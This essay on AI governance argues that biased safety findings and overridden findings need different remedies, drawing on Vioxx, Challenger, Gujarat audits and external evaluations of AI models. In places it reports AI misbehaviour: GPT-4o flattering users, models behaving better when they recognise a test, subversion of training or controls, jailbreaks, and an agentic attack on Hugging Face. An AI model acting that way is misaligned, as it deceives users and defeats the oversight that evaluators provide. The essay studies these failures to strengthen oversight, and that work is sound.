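# Remedies for biased findings and for overridden findings in AI governance

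## Biased findings and overridden findings

Much AI safety research, which studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, takes place inside the companies that sell the systems. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, runs evaluations before it releases a new model. These are structured tests of what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. The company's own staff usually choose the tests, read the results and decide whether to release the model, and the company earns money from the release. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, notes that AI firms do a large fraction of AI safety studies and have become more secretive about the results. Strauss, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, describe corporate research teams moving closer to product teams and keeping more findings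 internal.

Commercial interest can undermine this research in two ways. It can bias the findings, so that people act in good faith on wrong information, or it can lead the company to override correct findings. According to the matching argument, these two failures need different remedies.

### The path from question to decision

Commercial interest can influence every stage of producing a safety finding and responding to it. Someone chooses a question, designs a test, analyses the results and writes a report. Someone, often a different person, then decides what to do about the finding, and the company decides what, if anything, to tell the public.

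Bias can enter before any test exists. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes technology companies steering research away from the design of their products and towards the behaviour of users. For example, a study by Facebook, now Meta, argued that users were more responsible than the algorithm for polarization. Across many fields, researchers with industry support produce work more favourable to industry. This can happen even when the researchers are honest, because companies choose whom to fund.

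The test itself leaves more room for bias. Hiscott cites reporting that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned model to a public benchmark, different from the model it released. During analysis and reporting, staff can choose a convenient comparison or withhold a result. Finally, a company can say nothing publicly about what went wrong. In 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) complain in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them.

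Findings capture occurs when commercial interest changes safety evidence before it reaches the people who rely on it. This can happen at any stage up to the report, and again when the company speaks to the public. Decision capture occurs only at the decision, when decision-makers have accurate safety evidence but commercial interest leads them to act against it.

### Heart attacks missing from the VIGOR trial

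The VIGOR trial, funded by the drug company Merck, compared Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) with an older drug, naproxen, in patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Its main purpose was to compare harm to the stomach and gut, but the researchers also counted heart attacks. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. Five years later, *Expression of Concern*, by three of the journal's editors (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), reported that three heart attacks, all in patients on Vioxx, were missing from the data the journal had received. The editors recalculated the relative risk, which is the rate of heart attacks on Vioxx divided by the rate on naproxen.

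| Patients | Data | Heart attacks on Vioxx | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | As submitted | 17 | 4 | 4.25 |
| All | Complete | 20 | 4 | 5.00 |
| No medical need for aspirin | As submitted | 9 | 4 | 2.25 |
| No medical need for aspirin | Complete | 12 | 4 | 3.00 |

The overall figure was already high without the three cases, and the paper had presented it as naproxen lowering the risk, not Vioxx raising it. The omission mattered more for the patients with no medical need for aspirin, who were at low risk of a heart attack, because all three missing cases came from that group. Leaving them out supported the conclusion that the risk differed between patients who needed aspirin and patients who did not, and the editors called that conclusion misleading. Even the complete data leave much uncertainty about the low-risk group alone, with a confidence interval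 of 0.91 to 12.78.

An internal memorandum of 5 July 2000 showed that at least two of the authors knew about the three heart attacks four and a half months before publication. The editors also found that someone had deleted other cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before its first submission. In a statement quoted in *Journal: Merck Hid Vioxx Results* (CBS News, 2005), Merck replied that the three heart attacks occurred after the trial's cut-off date and did not materially change the conclusions. Fixing a cut-off in advance is normal practice, and it stops analysts from choosing the end date that makes their results look best. But Curfman said that authors routinely update their articles in the weeks before publication, and the cut-off does not explain the deletions.

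Merck also said it told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2000 about the extra heart attacks. If so, the regulator had the full count while doctors reading the journal had a lower one. Findings capture can therefore affect one audience and not another. The FDA put the data online in February 2001, and James Wright, an expert witness for law firms in the Vioxx litigation, told CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, that the *New England Journal* should have reacted then.

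In another set of Vioxx trials, the FDA was uninformed too. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review article, reports that in April 2001 Merck's own pooled analysis of two trials in Alzheimer's disease showed a significant increase in deaths. Merck did not disclose this to the FDA or publish it promptly. The analysis was accurate, and Merck's managers could have relied on it, but everyone outside the company had a biased record.

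### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Thiokol made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, whose joints used rubber O-rings to hold back hot gas. The forecast for launch time was about 26 degrees Fahrenheit (−3 °C). On the coldest earlier flight, with the O-rings at 53 degrees, soot had blown past the first seal, and the engineers did not want to launch below that temperature.

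NASA managers on the conference call objected. One of them, George Hardy, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer for about half an hour. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives then voted, without the engineers, to launch, according to engineer Roger Boisjoly's account on the Online Ethics Center's website. Challenger broke apart shortly after lift-off and its crew of seven died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself, against the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer".

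That last finding makes this a case of decision capture. Managers may overrule engineers, and Boisjoly told the Commission that he would never take that right away from them. Every launch carries some risk, and weighing risk against cost is part of a manager's job. An override counts as capture only if the people deciding would have chosen otherwise without the commercial stake.

This condition is hard to check, even with sworn testimony. The engineers could not quantify the danger, and soot had also passed a seal on a flight at 75 degrees. Lund testified that the burden of proof had switched that evening, leaving Thiokol trying to prove the motor would fail. Mason said NASA's remarks had made little difference to his thinking. Without the Commission's conclusion about the customer, the same facts could be consistent with an honest misjudgement.

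Also, the engineers' finding was clearly overridden only at Thiokol. The NASA officials with final authority never heard about the engineers' objections, and the Commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched had they known all the facts.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

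OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. The update did well in automated evaluations, and users liked it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with those of other users. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy to test that impression. It launched the update because of the users' reactions, and later described this as "the wrong call".

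*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a similar account with one important difference. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. If they are right, staff had a more specific warning than the company's account suggests. It is unclear how much of that warning reached the people who made the decision.

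There is less evidence about motive. By April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of the winning version were more likely to return each day. Return rates matter to revenue, but they are also some evidence that people find a product useful, which is how OpenAI's spokesperson explained the company's interest in them. A manager with no financial stake might also have trusted data on users' reactions over a few testers' unease. Neither account includes a document or a witness showing that the people who made the decision believed the testers and went ahead for growth.

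In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, and linked to a memo with a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That shows commercial pressure on the company, but six months after the April release. OpenAI's override of staff misgivings in that release is documented, and decision capture is a plausible but unproven explanation.

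The lack of a sycophancy evaluation raises a separate doubt about the earliest stage of the process. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems but had not yet made that research part of its release process. Commercial priorities may have caused the delay, but neither account establishes that.

### Regulatory capture and other neighbouring terms

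Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms. They stress that plenty of industry influence is not capture, because regulators need companies' technical knowledge. In their 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024, most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, though many worried about the industry's influence.

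Findings capture can contribute to regulatory capture. Experts in 10 of the 17 interviews named influence over academics as a channel for it, and experts in 9 named information management. A biased safety study that officials rely on could involve both channels. But a company can also bias a study that no official reads, or overrule its own engineers on a matter no regulator oversees.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) separates regulatory capture from epistemic capture, meaning industry influence over scientific knowledge and the media. Epistemic capture is the closest existing term to findings capture, but it is much broader and includes conference sponsorship and newspaper coverage as well as the content of studies. Neither category was designed to describe a company that has accurate evidence and disregards it. "Findings capture" and "decision capture"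 are analytical labels, not standard terms in the field.

### The matching argument

The argument for separate remedies has five premises.

1. Commercial interest can defeat safety research at two different points: before the evidence reaches the people who rely on it, or when people who have accurate evidence decide what to do.
2. Biased evidence needs correction by people who do not share the bias. Independent replication, a repeat of a study or test by people with no stake in the result, can provide this. So can outside access, which is permission for people who do not work for a developer to examine its models, records, systems or staff.
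3. More evidence does little when the deciders already have accurate evidence and override it. A second team of engineers confirming the danger to the O-rings would have told Thiokol's executives what their own engineers had just told them.
4. An overridden finding needs a change in who decides or in what an override costs. Board structures can give the decision to people with less to gain from a release. Disclosure duties oblige a company to reveal risks and decisions that it might prefer to keep private, and whistleblower protection lets employees report an override without losing their jobs.
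5. Remedies of this second kind do little to correct biased evidence. A board with full power to stop a release will approve it in good faith if the report in front of it leaves out the bad results, and an employee cannot report a risk that no one has tested for.

The conclusion is that each failure needs its own kind of remedy, and that a remedy for one does little for the other.

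## Independent replication of safety findings

According to the matching argument, people with no stake in a biased result can correct it by repeating the work. How much they correct depends on whether they reanalyse the original data, rerun the original test, or design a new test of the same claim.

Reanalysing the data exposes choices that staff made after seeing the results, such as picking a convenient subgroup. Rerunning the test exposes selective reporting. If a company ran a test ten times and published its best score, an outsider's single run will probably score lower. Neither method exposes a test design that favours the company, because the outsider uses the same design. If a company compares its model with an unusually weak rival, anyone who repeats the comparison will confirm the result. Only a new test, with other questions or another rival, can show how much the design contributed.

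Replication also requires a published claim, so it cannot check studies that a company never released or address questions that no one studied. Incomplete data cause a similar problem. The VIGOR paper omitted three heart attacks, and readers could not have found them by checking its arithmetic.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study by Ren and colleagues (2024), which found that many harmlessness benchmarks mostly tracked a model's general capabilities. Even if an independent team ran such a benchmark flawlessly and confirmed the score, the score would be poor evidence about harm.

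### Sponsorship and registration in medical trials

Medical researchers have compared industry-funded trials with other trials since the mid-1990s. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh and colleagues, gathered 75 papers that made this comparison for drugs and medical devices. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The risk ratios below divide the rate among industry-sponsored studies by the rate among the others.

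| Outcome | Papers | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 25 | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) |
| Results on harms favour the product | 4 | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) |
| Conclusions favour the product | 29 | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) |

Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked. The evidence on harms, the closest parallel to AI safety findings, is too limited to support a conclusion either way. A careful reader can catch the bias in the last row without replication, because the results and conclusions are in the same paper.

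Lundh and colleagues could not attribute the gap to poor methods. Sponsored trials did no worse on random assignment, follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes, and they more often had satisfactory blinding, which keeps participants or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. The cause may be choices that standard quality checks do not score, such as a weak comparison drug. A replication that copied the sponsor's protocol would repeat those choices. Companies may also fund trials of drugs they have good reason to expect will work, in which case part of the gap is not bias.

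*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the 303 trials with only industry funding and in 80% of the 106 trials with mixed funding. It classed only 5 of these 409 trials as making their data available. Outsiders who wanted to reanalyse the others had no access to the data or had to get it another way.

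Registering trials in advance limits selective reporting. Researchers enter a trial in a public register and name its primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did.

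None of the earlier trials were registered before publication and all of the later ones were, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin tested some alternative explanations. Comparison with a placebo was about as common before 2000 (60% of trials) as after (64%). Industry contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have produced more positive results, not fewer. However, approvals of new cardiovascular drugs had been falling since about 1998, and the later trials may have tested weaker treatments.

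The later trials provide better evidence for registration. In 12 of the 25, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to choose their main result afterwards, the share of positive trials might have been about the same as before 2000. An AI developer could take the same precaution by publishing its list of evaluations and pass marks before testing a model. Outsiders would then notice if a result was missing.

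### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Registration leaves open who should choose and pay the people doing the checking. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat addressed this directly. Since 1996, Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and many of them hire and pay a private audit firm for it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the system for a random half of 473 plants over two years. They made four changes:

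- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking measurements.
- Engineering colleges, which never competed for these audits, re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors with more accurate readings earned more.

At plants that remained in the existing system, auditors reported that 93% of readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, were within the legal limit. When the colleges re-measured, 59% of readings exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of readings as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors had probably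 not taken all of the measurements.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while re-measurement put only 14% there. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and the difference held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work under the two systems. The improvement therefore came from the change in incentives rather than from better auditors.

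On this evidence, a company under examination should neither choose its checker nor pay the checker directly, and someone else should check a sample of the checker's work. Duflo and colleagues tested these changes together, so their experiment cannot show which mattered most. They argue that each change depends on the others. Even with occasional re-checks, an auditor who hopes for repeat business from a plant still profits from a reputation for leniency. An auditor with a guaranteed assignment but too small a fee still has a reason to skip the measurements.

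Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants in the new system, mostly at the dirtiest ones. Duflo and colleagues think the plants expected the regulator to act on more reliable reports. That expectation was reasonable, since about 10% of the plants had had their water or electricity cut off as a penalty at least once in the year before the study. More reliable reports might have changed little if the regulator had been unwilling to use them.

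The lesson applies only partly to AI. Pollution auditors have standard methods for measuring particles in a chimney and a legal limit to compare the measurements with. AI evaluators often have neither, so two honest teams can reach different results. This makes a re-check a less reliable way to identify a dishonest team.

### What 300 trials without a failure can prove

Suppose a company tests whether its model will help with a dangerous request and reports no failures in 300 trials. If the model's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. This is the highest failure rate consistent with seeing no failures, at 95% confidence. For 300 trials, it is 1%. A model with that failure rate would fail about 10,000 times in a million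 such requests.

| Trials, all without a failure | Highest failure rate still reasonably possible | Chance of a clean result if the true rate is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 86% |
| 300 | 1% | 22% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1 in 3 million |

Small samples occur in practice. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, a report on the two models' safety tests, OpenAI gave o3 a perfect score for refusing requests for extremist propaganda. That category had only 30 prompts, so o3's true failure rate could still have been nearly 10%. The smaller model, o4-mini, failed on 2 of the 30, but this is weak evidence that o3 is safer. If the two models were equally safe and failed twice between them, both failures would fall to the same model about half the time.

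A larger replication narrows the range of plausible failure rates. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, the company in the example had a 22% chance of a clean result by luck, while an independent team running 3,000 trials should expect about 15 failures. Medical researchers have seen a milder version of this pattern. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* compared 120 very large clinical trials with smaller trials of the same treatments and found that they agreed on average, but the very large trials tended to have less favourable results than the smaller trials that came before them.

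Replication also helps when a company has run a test several times and can choose which result to publish. With the same failure rate of 0.5%, a company that runs five batches of 300 trials has a 72% chance of getting at least one batch with no failures. An outsider who reruns the test with one batch of 300 has only a 22% chance of getting the same result.

Rerunning a safety test, even with a larger sample, does not correct the bias if the company selected the prompts. Suppose its staff wrote 1,000 prompts, found that the model failed on 30 of them, and built the published test from 300 of the other 970. Outsiders will see few failures however many times they rerun those 300 prompts, because the model had already passed them all. A team that writes 300 new prompts of the same kind should expect about nine failures and has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of seeing none. New prompts also expose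 a model that has learned the answers to the published test during training.

### The re-test of o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and got a score of about 10% (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The claim was about capability, not safety, but the re-test illustrates how hard it can be to interpret a failed replication.

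The gap has innocent explanations. OpenAI had tested a pre-release version of o3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had also tested a pre-release version, said the public o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use, and ran with less computing power, according to a BusinessGhana news report. The benchmark had also grown from 180 problems to 290, and OpenAI's December results had included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. The company's headline number was therefore not necessarily false, but it described a version the public could not use. Epoch AI would have needed the December version to check the original claim.

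Epoch AI was also not fully independent. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them and had access to the solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else, so OpenAI could prevent a third team from repeating the test. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's funding became public only when the company announced o3's score.

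The 50 problems with withheld solutions guard against a developer training on the answers, but not against mistakes in the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Anyone who reran the old version would have reproduced its errors.

### Cross-tests between OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models and published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface. The Claude models were about as good as OpenAI's best models at protecting secrets in their instructions, but they did worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In tests for false answers, the Claude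 models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions and got more of them wrong.

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found o3 the most robust of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. None of the models seemed seriously misaligned.

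OpenAI and Anthropic's work was mostly not replication in the strict sense, because each company used its own tests. But OpenAI said that Anthropic's results for OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, supported its own internal findings. Anthropic's tests also covered subjects OpenAI had not prioritized, such as whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour by models. A second team with its own tests can therefore raise questions the developer had given less attention, which an exact repeat cannot do.

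The tests had weaknesses as comparisons between models. For one test, OpenAI's testers found prompts by probing particular models and then replayed them to the others. Such prompts can miss the other models' weak points. OpenAI noted that the Claude models' good scores on this test were to be expected, since the prompts targeted its own models. In one jailbreak test, Claude seemed to do worse than o3 until OpenAI accounted for errors by its automatic grader.

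Both companies also had a stake in the outcome. Each could gain from bad results for its competitor, which made it less tempting to be lenient. But each needed the other's cooperation, and a company that expects a rival to test its models may hesitate to be harsh. The results appeared after OpenAI had launched GPT-5, too late to influence the release of the models tested.

Anthropic (2026) has since run simulations of harmful behaviour by AI agents on its own models and those of five other developers, including Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek. Testing many developers' models in the same way makes it harder for any one developer to rely on a favourable test of its own. However, Anthropic designed the simulations and was assessing its own models among others. Its researchers were also looking for misalignment, so the simulations can show that a behaviour is possible but not how common it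 is in ordinary use.

### Topics with little research to replicate

All of these checks begin with a question someone chose to study. Strauss and colleagues examined which questions researchers choose, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large AI companies and six US universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. Of these papers, 1,178 concern safety and reliability. They searched the titles and abstracts of the full set for words linked to high-risk uses and effects, and about 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers matched. The table gives the numbers for five of the eight areas, with joint papers divided according to each institution's share of the authors.

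| Area | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including false answers and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| Medicine | 9 | 53 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy and similar behaviour | 6 | 16 |

Universities produced more than twice as many papers as companies, so every row should show some difference. Allowing for that, companies published far fewer papers than expected on medicine and misinformation, slightly fewer on persuasion and sycophancy, and more on accuracy. None of either group's papers on persuasion and similar behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or with users forming relationships with them.

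These figures probably understate what companies know. The count leaves out system cards, where developers report many of their safety tests, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words. The low share among universities suggests that commercial interest is only part of the explanation. Strauss and colleagues also blame a research tradition that concentrates on existential risk. Access to data is another obstacle. To study how chatbots affect users, university researchers would need records of real use, which the companies hold.

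## Outside access to AI companies

Anyone can try to replicate a published test on a released model. To check anything else, outsiders need access from the developer. Developers can grant access at five levels, and each level lets outsiders check more claims than the one before.

### Five levels of access

| Access | Example of a claim an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Public interface | The released model refuses 99% of requests for help with a weapon. |
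| Pre-release model | The model stayed below a danger threshold before release, even without its safeguards. |
| Model internals | The model's good behaviour in tests does not depend on recognizing the tests. |
| Training records and internal deployments | Training never rewarded deception, and the model never attempted it when staff used it. |
| Employee-like access | The published report matches what the company's staff know and leaves out nothing important. |

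An outsider with an account on the public interface can send a model prompts and count the harmful answers. OpenAI tested the Claude models this way in 2025. But the answers come from the whole product, which may include a filter that blocks dangerous text after the model has written it. An outsider who sees a refusal cannot tell whether the model or the filter was responsible. The difference matters if someone steals the model, because the thief can run it without the filter.

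Testing a model before release can still influence the decision to release it, and the developer can give testers a version with the safeguards switched off. OpenAI values outside assessors as a protection against self-confirmation, and sets confidentiality and publication terms for their work. Outside testers often have little time before release. Some have had less than a week, while others have had more than 20 working days. A tester with a few days can run existing tests but has little chance to design new ones or investigate a surprising result.

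Model internals include the weights, which are the numbers set by training, and the activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it handles a prompt. Apollo Research (2026), a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that evaluators need access to internals because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. Such a model may behave better in the test, and its answers alone will not reveal this. With access to the internals, evaluators can look for activity associated with recognizing a test, suppress it, and see whether the model still behaves well. Sharing internals creates a security risk for the developer. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), who also want evaluators to examine more than outputs, describe technical safeguards for giving them remote access.

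Training records show how a model came to behave as it does. Apollo Research lists what an assessor could examine: checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), the model's attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received, and the developer's response to warning signs. If a model learned to cheat halfway through training and the developer then trained the cheating away, the finished model might pass every test, but the records would show what happened. Records can also contain unpublished test results. Internal deployments, in which staff use a model that the company has not released and may never release, leave similar records.

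A company can share some of this material without giving outsiders unrestricted access. In 2025, METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. In such an arrangement, evaluators must know what to ask for, and the company chooses what to hand over.

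An embedded evaluator, who works inside the developer with nearly the access of an employee, can find information that nobody thought to offer. For example, an evaluator with access to OpenAI's Slack might have found the channel that staff reportedly set up to discuss GPT-4o's sycophancy. Interviews with employees also help evaluators find their blind spots, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

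### Apollo Research's case for earlier testing

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model's final checkpoint shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. The first is evaluation awareness. The second is that some of the worst risks may arise during internal deployment, long before release, for example if a misaligned model interferes with the training of its successor. The third is that risk depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model. An outsider with only the model cannot find out whether the company monitors every deployment or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm.

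Its main example is an attack in 2026 by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research says that the problem arose much earlier in development and that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught it. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it intends to carry out assessments of training. Its argument about timing still holds, because a test just before release cannot prevent harm that a model has already done.

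*Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published the next day, proposes a design. The developer states its safety claims, the embedded evaluators look for evidence that would confirm or refute them, and the public gets a report. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies the design to subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or the controls on it. Developers should be able to make four claims with confidence:

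1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations, including deliberate attempts to provoke it, find no tendency towards subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, someone would detect it.

Stating claims in advance has the same advantage as registering a medical trial, but such claims are much easier to refute than to confirm. A single attempt at subversion would refute the third claim. If evaluators read a random sample of 3,000 internal sessions and found no attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1% by the rule of three, or 1,000 attempts in a million sessions. That estimate assumes evaluators would recognize an attempt, which depends on the fourth claim.

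Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that verification is the right goal yet. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about loss of control are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, as scientists do.

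Her objection is strongest when a company writes its own claims, because it can word them to exclude a known problem. Apollo Research's four claims partly avoid this because an outsider drafted them, but they cover only subversion, so an assessor who tested all four could miss a problem like sycophancy. An open investigation could find such a problem, but it has no agreed end point, and a company can more easily dismiss its results as one group's interpretation.

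Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about development. This is the matching argument's point about overridden findings, and Apollo is making it even though the remedy it wants to provide is for biased findings.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Both companies also made commitments on outside evaluation under the White House Accord.

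Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Outside evaluators can see that material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), METR's team can use internal tools and systems on almost the same terms as Anthropic's risk-assessment staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic also provided equipment and a workspace.

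OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares Anthropic's arrangement with the two OpenAI pilots whose assessors published the most about their terms. Its details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

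| Term | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research | OpenAI with Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments, using internal tools and systems | Subversion during training, evaluations and internal deployment | Quality of selected alignment evaluations |
| Staff | Six | Six | A team that OpenAI approves in advance |
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive information | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
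| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, without results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's other two assessors, METR and Goodfire, have different tasks. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success at tasks), and it sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, thinks this looks like contract work.

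Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can see at least one internal-only model and the raw reasoning of several models. For anything more it must ask OpenAI, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Von Arx told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's Slack. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no established standards, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected the relationships to deepen.

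METR declines cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. The companies still chose their checkers, but neither checker depends on a fee from the company it checks. Dependence on such fees was one of the problems with Gujarat's pollution auditors.

**Redaction and delay.** OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication and to remove confidential information. Apollo Research and Transluce may explain how redactions affect their conclusions, and METR may do the same at Anthropic. Transluce will also give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so managers cannot hide a result from the committee by redacting it.

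Two of OpenAI's restrictions on publication could hide the problems that embedded evaluators are there to find. Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models, where Apollo Research argues some of the worst risks arise first. Apollo Research may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the assessors can establish it independently. If an employee described a test result that managers had hidden, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo Research could then report the refusal, but not what the employee had said.

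**Ending the arrangement.** OpenAI's pilots with Apollo Research and Transluce expire after a few months or weeks, and continuing them will require new agreements. Transluce and OpenAI intend to start a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Anthropic's commitment has no end date, but the company made it unilaterally and no law requires it to keep the commitment.

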